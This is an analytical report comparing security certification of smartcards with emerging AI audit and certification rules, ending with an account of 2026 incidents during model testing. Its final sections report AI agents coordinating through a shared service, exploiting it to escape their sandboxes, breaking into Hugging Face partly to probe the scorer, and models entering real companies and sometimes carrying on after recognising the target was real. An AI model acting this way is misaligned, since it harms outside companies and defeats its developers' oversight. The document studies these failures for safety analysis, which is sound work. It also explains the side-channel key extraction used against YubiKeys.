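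Estonians relied on identity cards with such chips, including for voting online. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed how the Estonian government learned of the problem. The researchers who found it had warned Infineon before they published. On 20 June 2017, an affected Austrian health provider sent all EU member states an incident report that named two vulnerable products and their vendor, which had built on Infineon's chips. Neither product was the Estonian card, and the government learned that it had a problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections.

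Following references from the certificates of the two products in the Austrian report would not have led to the Estonian card. Those certificates refer to two certified chips, and more than a hundred other certificates are connected to those chips. The Estonian card's certificate is not among them, because the card used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues could find it only by starting from every chip that contained the library, which took some expert judgement.

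The certificates fell short in two ways. The evaluators missed a flaw in something they were supposed to examine. The certificates' references also led from one product to another, so officials who knew exactly which card they had bought could still overlook the library it depended on.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's chips were in the news again in September 2024, when *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described how Roche's firm, NinjaLab, had extracted the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when logging in to websites. Anyone who has the secret key can make a working copy of the device.

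The weakness was in how the chip signs messages with a standard method called ECDSA. For each signature the chip picks a new secret number *k* and produces two public numbers, *r* and *s*. Let *h* be a condensed form of the message, *d* the device's permanent secret key, and *N* a fixed public number. Then

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod N

where "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* in this arithmetic. An attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the permanent key:

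d = r⁻¹ × (s × k − h) mod N

Infineon's library calculated k⁻¹ with a procedure whose steps varied slightly in duration depending on the numbers involved. A probe close to the chip could detect these differences in its electromagnetic emissions. The library first multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too short. Roche needed a few minutes with the opened device and then about 24 hours of computing.

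Roche estimates that the flaw survived 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. His diagram of Infineon's chip families shows 77 certification reports. Product designers had chosen these chips for their resistance to this kind of attack, and slides from his talk quote a product description that advertises certification up to "EAL6+ (high)". The evaluators missed the flaw even though they were looking for the kind of attack that users cared about. Unlike the Windows 2000 evaluation, evaluations of such chips cannot assume a friendly setting, because they have to consider an attacker who is holding the chip.

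If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all would miss it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. So the chance per evaluation was probably much lower, and the evaluations were probably not independent. Additional evaluations add little when all the evaluators hold the same beliefs, and these evaluators shared a body of known attacks. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this type on the procedure, which other researchers had described as safe.

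Owners can't update the software in a YubiKey, so every YubiKey 5 made before Yubico switched to its own library in May 2024 remains vulnerable. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that other products with German certificates apparently had the flaw too and had to be recertified with updated software. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) reports that the security company NCC Group worked on reproducing the attack at someone's request.

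### Vulnerabilities across all certified products

A 2023 study by Janovsky and colleagues, from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, compared certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. It found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates and for 274 of 3,725 archived ones.

Together these make up about 7 percent of certificates, but the true share is almost certainly higher. The researchers could match only 684 products to entries in the database, and the smartcard industry doesn't use it as its main channel for reporting flaws. They also couldn't tell automatically whether a flaw was in the part of the product that the laboratory had examined. They counted flaws in any part, because they thought buyers would expect a certificate to cover the whole product. Their count therefore measures how often buyers were exposed, not how often laboratories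 made mistakes.

About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. This is partly to be expected, because a laboratory can't look up a flaw that nobody has reported. Vendors' behaviour afterwards is more troubling. The researchers read 25 maintenance updates, the documents that extend a certificate after small changes. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before it. Several others argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons in a report that the public can't read.

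In a later study, *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped which certified products rely on which others. They found 2,712 references among 5,394 products and trained a program that distinguishes reused components from predecessors with roughly 90 percent accuracy. About 62 percent of smartcard products reuse another certified product, compared with under 3 percent of other products. In November 2023, 23 percent of all valid smartcards relied on just ten products, all of them chips. The most relied-on product, with 77 others depending on it, was a chip with the library vulnerable to ROCA.

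A reference doesn't prove that a flaw would spread, because a product may use only part of a component. The researchers therefore checked 245 references by hand and found that in 69 percent of them the product used the whole component. They left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big to check. Laboratories had usually evaluated the most widely used chips to high levels. This is sensible, but when they miss a flaw in one of these chips, many certificates are wrong at once.

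### The certifier as a dependency

A bank that buys a chip because of its certificate, and skips its own tests, depends on the work of the laboratory that evaluated the chip, the scheme that supervises the laboratory, and the standard that determines what the laboratory has to examine. A bad evaluation doesn't make the chip less secure, but if any of the three fails, a faulty chip can end up in the bank's cards.

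A certification standard can fail by leaving out part of the system. Ross Anderson gives the example of electronic signatures. EU rules require businesses to recognise signatures made with certified smartcards. The card has no screen, so people read the document on a computer, which the certificate doesn't cover. Malware on that computer can show them one document and send the card a different one to sign, even if the card itself works securely.

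Schemes differ in strictness. Anderson reports that people in the industry consider German evaluations almost impossibly difficult and Spanish and Hungarian ones easy. He gives no measurements of rigour, and one that does exist does not show Germany to be especially strict. Some schemes require a new evaluation of components older than 18 months when a product builds on them. Janovsky and colleagues found that the Dutch scheme broke this rule in 1 percent of cases, the French in 19 percent and the German in 23 percent. They caution that some re-evaluations may never have been published.

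Anderson's main concern is incentives. Under the European model the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so vendors shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or works fastest. A laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson writes that this never happened under the European scheme. The bank or citizen who would suffer from a bad evaluation isn't the laboratory's customer. Insurers did better because they paid for much of the fire damage themselves when they set up their own laboratory in 1894 to test for fire risks.

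Shopping around for a laboratory can raise a vendor's chance of getting a faulty product certified. Suppose each of five laboratories would miss a certain flaw with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A vendor who uses one laboratory has a 10 percent chance of getting the product through, but one who can keep trying until one of the five passes it has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Most vendors can't afford five evaluations, but they don't need them if they already know which laboratory is the most lenient.

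Few shopkeepers would have known the difference between an "evaluated" device for entering card PINs and a "certified" one. Patel describes a certified device that attackers defeated by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. In Anderson's account, however, Visa said that such devices had been evaluated under the Common Criteria. When they turned out to be insecure, the British authority GCHQ replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it or claimed that the devices were "certified".

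Anderson concludes that certification often became a way to avoid liability. A bank that buys a certified product can say it did what the rules required, whether or not the product works. His account rests mostly on long experience and cases he knew, so it is better evidence of how evaluations go wrong than of how often they do.

### What evaluation achieves

Evaluation is still useful, because evaluators find flaws before customers do. Patel describes devices that support only nine of the twelve encryption options in their security target, and devices that accept a digital certificate the evaluator has deliberately broken. The vendor then has to correct the product or withdraw the claim, and either outcome is better for buyers than a false claim. He also thinks the search for known vulnerabilities reliably catches flaws that are easy to find and those inherited from old components, provided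 the vendor discloses what the product contains.

The sec-certs data offer some evidence that evaluation helps. Among products other than smartcards, those certified at higher levels had less severe vulnerabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.28, but not noticeably fewer. Janovsky and colleagues call correlations of this size strong, but "modest" seems fairer. The correlation also doesn't show that evaluation was the cause, because vendors who pay for a higher level may already be more careful.

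Evaluation probably also makes attacks harder. To clone a YubiKey, an attacker has to get hold of it, open it, and have expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche's project took two years, with long breaks. He still advises people to keep using their vulnerable keys, because the keys protect them against fake login pages, which are a much more common danger. Infineon offered to let NinjaLab check its repaired library, but NinjaLab declined because it would have had to work without the source code. Roche preferred to leave the check to the evaluation laboratory, which can read the code, even though he had just shown that such laboratories could miss a serious flaw for 14 years.

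The strongest argument for the Common Criteria is that vendors must write down their assumptions. In an attack called Minerva, researchers traced the leak in a certified smartcard to a certified toolbox of cryptographic functions. The toolbox's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against such leaks. The card's makers had probably used the fast set by mistake, which the researchers could tell only because the toolbox's vendor had documented the difference. Roche also used public certification documents to identify the chips his attack might affect.

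The same habit would have helped in the pharmacy example. The checker's certificate would be the same for systems B and C. But the checker's security target would include the assumption that every order passes through the checker, and an engineer who read it could see that system C violates this assumption because some orders skip the checker. An assessor who works through one of the four policy lists doesn't have to write that assumption down.

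Patel doubts that the rest of the method carries over easily to machine learning. Common Criteria tests cover a list of claimed functions one at a time, but a model's behaviour is learned and has no such list. Each retraining also produces a new version of the model. He is unsure what a security requirement for a classifier should specify. Written assumptions are less of a problem, since a hospital can require that every order pass through the checker without knowing how the model arrives at a dose.

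## What AI certification and audit rules examine

The rules for certifying and auditing AI are newer than the Common Criteria, and several won't take effect until 2027 or 2028. The same four questions apply to each: what the assessor examines, what she compares it with, who she is, and whether anyone has to state what safety depends on.

To illustrate the last question, suppose a developer has a language model that can provide enough biological information to help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer claims that no customer can get this help because a filter checks every answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The claim depends on the filter detecting dangerous answers and on every answer passing through it. But one large business customer has a faster connection that skips the filter. An assessor who tests only the filter won't find this fault, which is the same as the one in pharmacy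 system C.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. One consists of AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The other consists of uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including biometrics, recruitment, exam grading and decisions on public benefits. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for both groups:

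- **Article 9:** the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, manages risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Article 10:** the training and test data are suitable for the purpose.
- **Article 11:** the provider writes technical documentation.
- **Article 12:** the system keeps logs.
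- **Article 13:** the instructions explain the system's limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.
- **Article 14:** people can oversee the system and stop it.
- **Article 15:** the system is accurate, robust and secure, including against corrupted training data and inputs designed to fool it.

This resembles the policy lists, but the technical documentation goes further. Under Annex IV, the provider must explain how the software components feed into one another, record the assumptions behind the main design choices, and describe foreseeable sources of risk. If the vendor of pharmacy system C did this carefully, its description would show the shortcut around the checker. The vendor wouldn't have to say which components could make a given safety claim false, so the assessor would need to work that out from the description. Most buyers couldn't, because the provider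 keeps the documentation for the authorities and doesn't have to publish it.

Providers often assess their own systems. For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its documentation and quality management and then declares that the system conforms. A provider of biometric systems may do this only if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it has to go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

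The Act's preamble defends self-assessment by saying that professional certifiers have little experience with such systems outside product safety. It describes limiting outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. The point about certifiers' capacity is reasonable, but it doesn't address Laux and colleagues' objection about developers' incentives.

A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products and four for the uses in Annex III. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The certificate therefore remains valid through more changes than one under the Common Criteria, but the assessor has to judge the planned changes before the provider makes them.

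### The missing standards

Articles 9 to 15 leave many details unspecified. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply them in harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, though the authorities can still challenge the system.

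The standards will therefore determine much of what an assessor looks for, and they are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so in October 2025. At that point, the standards bodies hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Following a draft does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

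The delay was a main reason for postponing the rules. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Evidence of how well the assessments work won't be available until providers carry them out in earnest.

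### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the relevant one here.

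A developer that signs this chapter must first consider at least four harms: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then analyses each risk, sets criteria for an acceptable level with a safety margin, and decides whether to go ahead. It must also name the kinds of attackers its security measures should withstand.

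The developer sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 of the chapter requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. If one of the stated conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

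In the virus example, the developer would have to justify its claim by describing the filter, and then ask what would defeat that justification. One obvious possibility is an answer that skips the filter. If the developer had written this down, anyone who later set up the fast connection could have seen that it undermined the report.

The requirement has gaps, though. The developer only has to state reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the Code gives no method for finding them, such as tracing every route from the model to a customer. A developer can also base its justification largely on tests showing that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and may then say little about the filter.

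Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. These evaluators examine the model more than the argument, so the AI Office is the outside reader best placed to notice a missing condition. The public may get only a summary of the report.

Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission argued that the Code increased legal certainty, and promised signatories a simpler way to show compliance. Both sides have a point, since a developer that must state when its own argument fails gives a regulator a statement it can use against the developer, which is also why the statement is useful.

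### ISO/IEC 42001

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. It doesn't cover the safety of any AI product, though someone who sees the certificate mentioned on a sales page could easily think it does.

The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation writes down which ones it applies and justifies leaving out the others. It also chooses the scope of the certificate, which may cover only one department. An outside certification body then checks the arrangements, usually in a three-year cycle with a visit each year.

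Under some of the controls, the organisation should document the data, tools, computing resources and people that its AI systems depend on, and divide responsibilities with its suppliers. An auditor could well discover that nobody at the maker of pharmacy system B was responsible for updating the table of maximum doses, which would be a valuable finding. But the makers of systems A and B could both earn the certificate without explaining to a hospital what stands between the model and the dispensing machine.

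### Illinois and the annual audit

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and states have begun to write their own rules. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois went further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

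The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts with a harm, as a security policy would. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

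From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer approaches ten topics, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, judging whether safeguards are adequate, and protecting unreleased models from theft. Another topic is the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around its oversight mechanisms. To address this risk properly, a developer has to treat its own model as a possible attacker.

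The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. She needs access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee can't depend on the result, although the developer chooses and pays her.

The weakness is that the developer writes much of the standard for its own audit. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but sets few minimum requirements for each. Suppose the developer in the virus example promises in its framework to test the filter every three months and have a senior manager approve each release. The auditor finds that it did both and reports that it complied. But if the framework doesn't mention how customers connect to the model, she may have no reason to look for the connection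 that skips the filter.

Another provision could also cover the fault. It bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer publicly claimed that every answer passes through the filter while knowing about the exception, it could face a penalty. But the law doesn't require such a specific claim, and a cautious lawyer might advise a vaguer one.

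The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Publication may put more pressure on developers, who must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Pritzker said the law makes Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls the audit a move from transparency to verification. The outside auditor does check what companies previously reported about themselves, but mainly verifies that they did what they promised. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, likewise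 describes the audit as a check of compliance with the section on frameworks.

### California's rules for auditors

California has focused on who may conduct an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from selling certain AI audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit.

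Revisions to California's SB 813 changed what an auditor would examine. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. A later version, analysed by a California Assembly committee, defined a covered audit as an audit of an AI system or model, either for compliance with state law or under an advanced safety standard.

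The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The audit now examines the company's arrangements around the model rather than the model itself. In a lawsuit, a company's having had such an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency must also announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

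Dropping the presumption of reasonable care was probably wise, given how vendors have used security certificates to avoid blame. The final, narrower definition of an audit is less welcome, because an audit under it may show only that a company has the controls that state law requires. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, however, describes audits of AI systems and models. It also reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the laws by saying that Californians deserve to know that AI systems are safe and secure, and that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework".

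According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, each audit report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Most of the other regimes lack a requirement to describe limitations. An auditor who hadn't examined how customers connect to the model could say so there, but readers still wouldn't know whether safety depends on what she left out.

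KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the two laws. Their support isn't surprising, because the laws put obligations on auditors but don't require developers to use them. A separate law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

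California may go further. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to open the registry that year, well before the laws required. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing these organisations inside AI companies, having them verify companies' risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify. An auditor who checked a company's risk assessment would come closer to examining its dependencies than one who checked its controls, provided that the company had written those dependencies down.

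### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

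One commitment in the accord resembles a security policy. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text, under which the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An engineer could use that sentence to ask which components would have to fail before a model broke into somebody's computer.

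The external auditor, by contrast, assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The airport screeners of 2001 were operating as intended when they let short knives through. In the virus example, the filter works as intended on every answer it receives, and an auditor could truthfully report this. She will find the answers that never reach the filter only if she asks whether the controls are sufficient, which the accord doesn't require her to do.

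The accord also leaves the choice of auditor and method to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, criticises the accord for what the headline calls a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, could gain from stricter auditor requirements, but her question deserves an answer, because a national scheme at least supervises the laboratories that test products under the Common Criteria.

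Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant step and said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories wrote, however, that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops.

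### Which rules come closest

The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a statement of dependencies, because a developer has to say when its argument for safety would fail. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come next, because they require a description of how the components connect, from which a capable assessor could work out the dependencies. Illinois specifies the harms more precisely than either, but its auditor mostly checks whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself.

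Outsiders may see the least of the documents in which developers must explain the most. A Model Report under the Code goes to the AI Office, and the technical documentation of a high-risk system stays with the provider and the authorities. Illinois, however, requires developers to publish a redacted audit report. Some of this secrecy is justified because a full list of the ways to defeat a safeguard would also help an attacker. But to find out whether his own connection skips the filter, a customer would need to see at least that part of the report.

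| Regime | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Who assesses | Must anyone state what safety depends on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** (from December 2027 and August 2028) | The AI system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | Articles 9 to 15, with harmonised standards to add detail | Usually the provider for uses in Annex III; a notified body for some biometric systems and many products | Partly: the provider describes components, assumptions and sources of risk |
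| **EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter** (voluntary) | The model, its risks and the safeguards | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk, within the Code's rules | The developer, usually with independent evaluators; the AI Office receives the report | Largely: the developer justifies its decision and states foreseeable conditions that would defeat the justification |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** (voluntary) | An organisation's management system | The standard's requirements and the controls that apply | A certification body | No, although the organisation documents its resources and suppliers' responsibilities |
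| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | A large developer's compliance and internal controls | The law's requirements and the developer's own framework | An independent auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | No, although the framework covers safeguards and ways around oversight |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** (audits optional) | Internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | State law and the auditor's stated methods | A registered auditor, who may also have a state designation | No, but the auditor must describe the audit's limitations |
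| **White House accord** (voluntary) | Controls, monitoring and detection | Whether they operate as intended | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator | No |

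## What safety depended on in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Nobody had told the models to attack these companies. The developers all relied on roughly the same safety claim, that no agent would enter an outsider's computer during a test. The claim was false in every case, so the incidents provide real dependencies to compare with the invented ones in the pharmacy examples.

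### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests. That left the sandboxes as the main protection for outsiders.

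According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got the software packages they needed from a shared internal service, so that no sandbox had to contact the public internet. They discovered that they could leave one another messages on this service. Then they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it and reached the internet.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

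Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

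Their account of the motive is more convincing because they studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, although they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact what they wrote. In a shorter post on the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The most detailed evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself.

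OpenAI's sandboxes had the same fault as pharmacy system C. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct route to the internet, but they could reach another through a shared package service. An inventory of components, as NIST recommends, would have included this service, because OpenAI had put it there on purpose. But an assessor would have had to ask what an agent could reach through it to see the danger. She could have done this without knowing about the flaw, by writing "the package service must not give agents a way out" and then asking what enforced that.

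An assessor working from NIST's listed properties would probably not have focused on the model's isolation. Assessors who check whether a model is "secure and resilient" usually imagine an outside attacker, but here the attacker was the model itself. NIST's definition of safety applies "under defined conditions", and a developer could reasonably have made isolation one of them. The model might then have counted as safe without anyone checking that it was isolated.

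### The alerts before the attack

The claim also depended on people. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

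Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a sooner response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board. It did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

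An assessor checking for human oversight would have found much of what she was looking for, including monitoring tools, staff on call, and people who investigated alerts. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work rather than on research tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Safety therefore depended on someone with the authority to stop a test understanding what the alerts meant, which is a narrower condition than human oversight.

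### One supplier, four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents that spanned six runs and affected three real organisations. All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, a startup that tests models for several large developers. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's machine to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did.

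In the incident Anthropic considers most serious, a model reached several hundred rows of data at a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a later reassessment raised the count to four incidents and seven runs, all with the same partner.

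Three other developers had similar cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed one on 4 August, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Meta confirmed another in a statement that *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes from a news report. Google's case became public in September, as *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported.

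| Developer | What its models did | What the developer says about Irregular's part |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Entered the systems of three organisations, in the incidents it disclosed in July | A misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access open, and neither noticed |
| **OpenAI** | Exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target | A misconfiguration in the testing environment gave the models internet access |
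| **Meta** | Exploited a vulnerability at another company | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" gave the model internet access |
| **Google** | Entered the systems of three companies in May | Its testing partner has since changed its processes |

Meta blames Irregular more plainly than the other developers do. Google's public statement is vaguer, but Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. Four competitors therefore depended on one supplier's configuration, much as many smartcard makers depended on Infineon's library. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) calls Irregular a startup "trusted by top AI labs". It was also trusted in the security engineer's sense, because the labs' security depended on it.

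Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally left internet access open and didn't notice that its fictional company shared a name with a real domain. It traces the issue to a "single evaluation scenario" and denies that the cases are materially separate incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents had different scenarios but shared the open connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents into one. For the companies whose systems the models entered, he is surely right. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular also declined to say whether other clients had the same problem,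 so outsiders can't tell how many developers shared the dependency.

Irregular may not have been solely responsible for the mistake. The company sometimes opens internet access on purpose, because real attackers use the internet. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that they had different expectations of how the tests would run. If so, the fault resembles the mismatch between the self-driving car's brakes and its software. Assessors who examined Irregular and Anthropic separately might have found each company following its own plan and missed the mismatch.

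More reading of transcripts would have been a slow way to find the problem. If somebody had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶

or about 4 percent. Trying to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines would probably have revealed the connection in a minute. Anthropic mentions checking all internet access paths before a test among the measures that could have helped.

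NIST's provisions on third parties come close to covering this dependency, but they mostly concern software, data and models that a company builds into its system, and Irregular supplied none of these. A careful company might still have included its tester under supply chain risks. But people usually expect a tester to provide evidence about danger, and in this case the tests caused the harm.

### The models' own behaviour

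Safety also depended on what the models did with an open connection. Irregular says that in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, and the models that left it behaved differently from one another. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were not controlled comparisons.

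Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. The checks may have worked if the policy was that a model must stop once it realises it is in an outsider's system, but if the policy was that a model must never enter one, they had failed by the time Gemini stopped.

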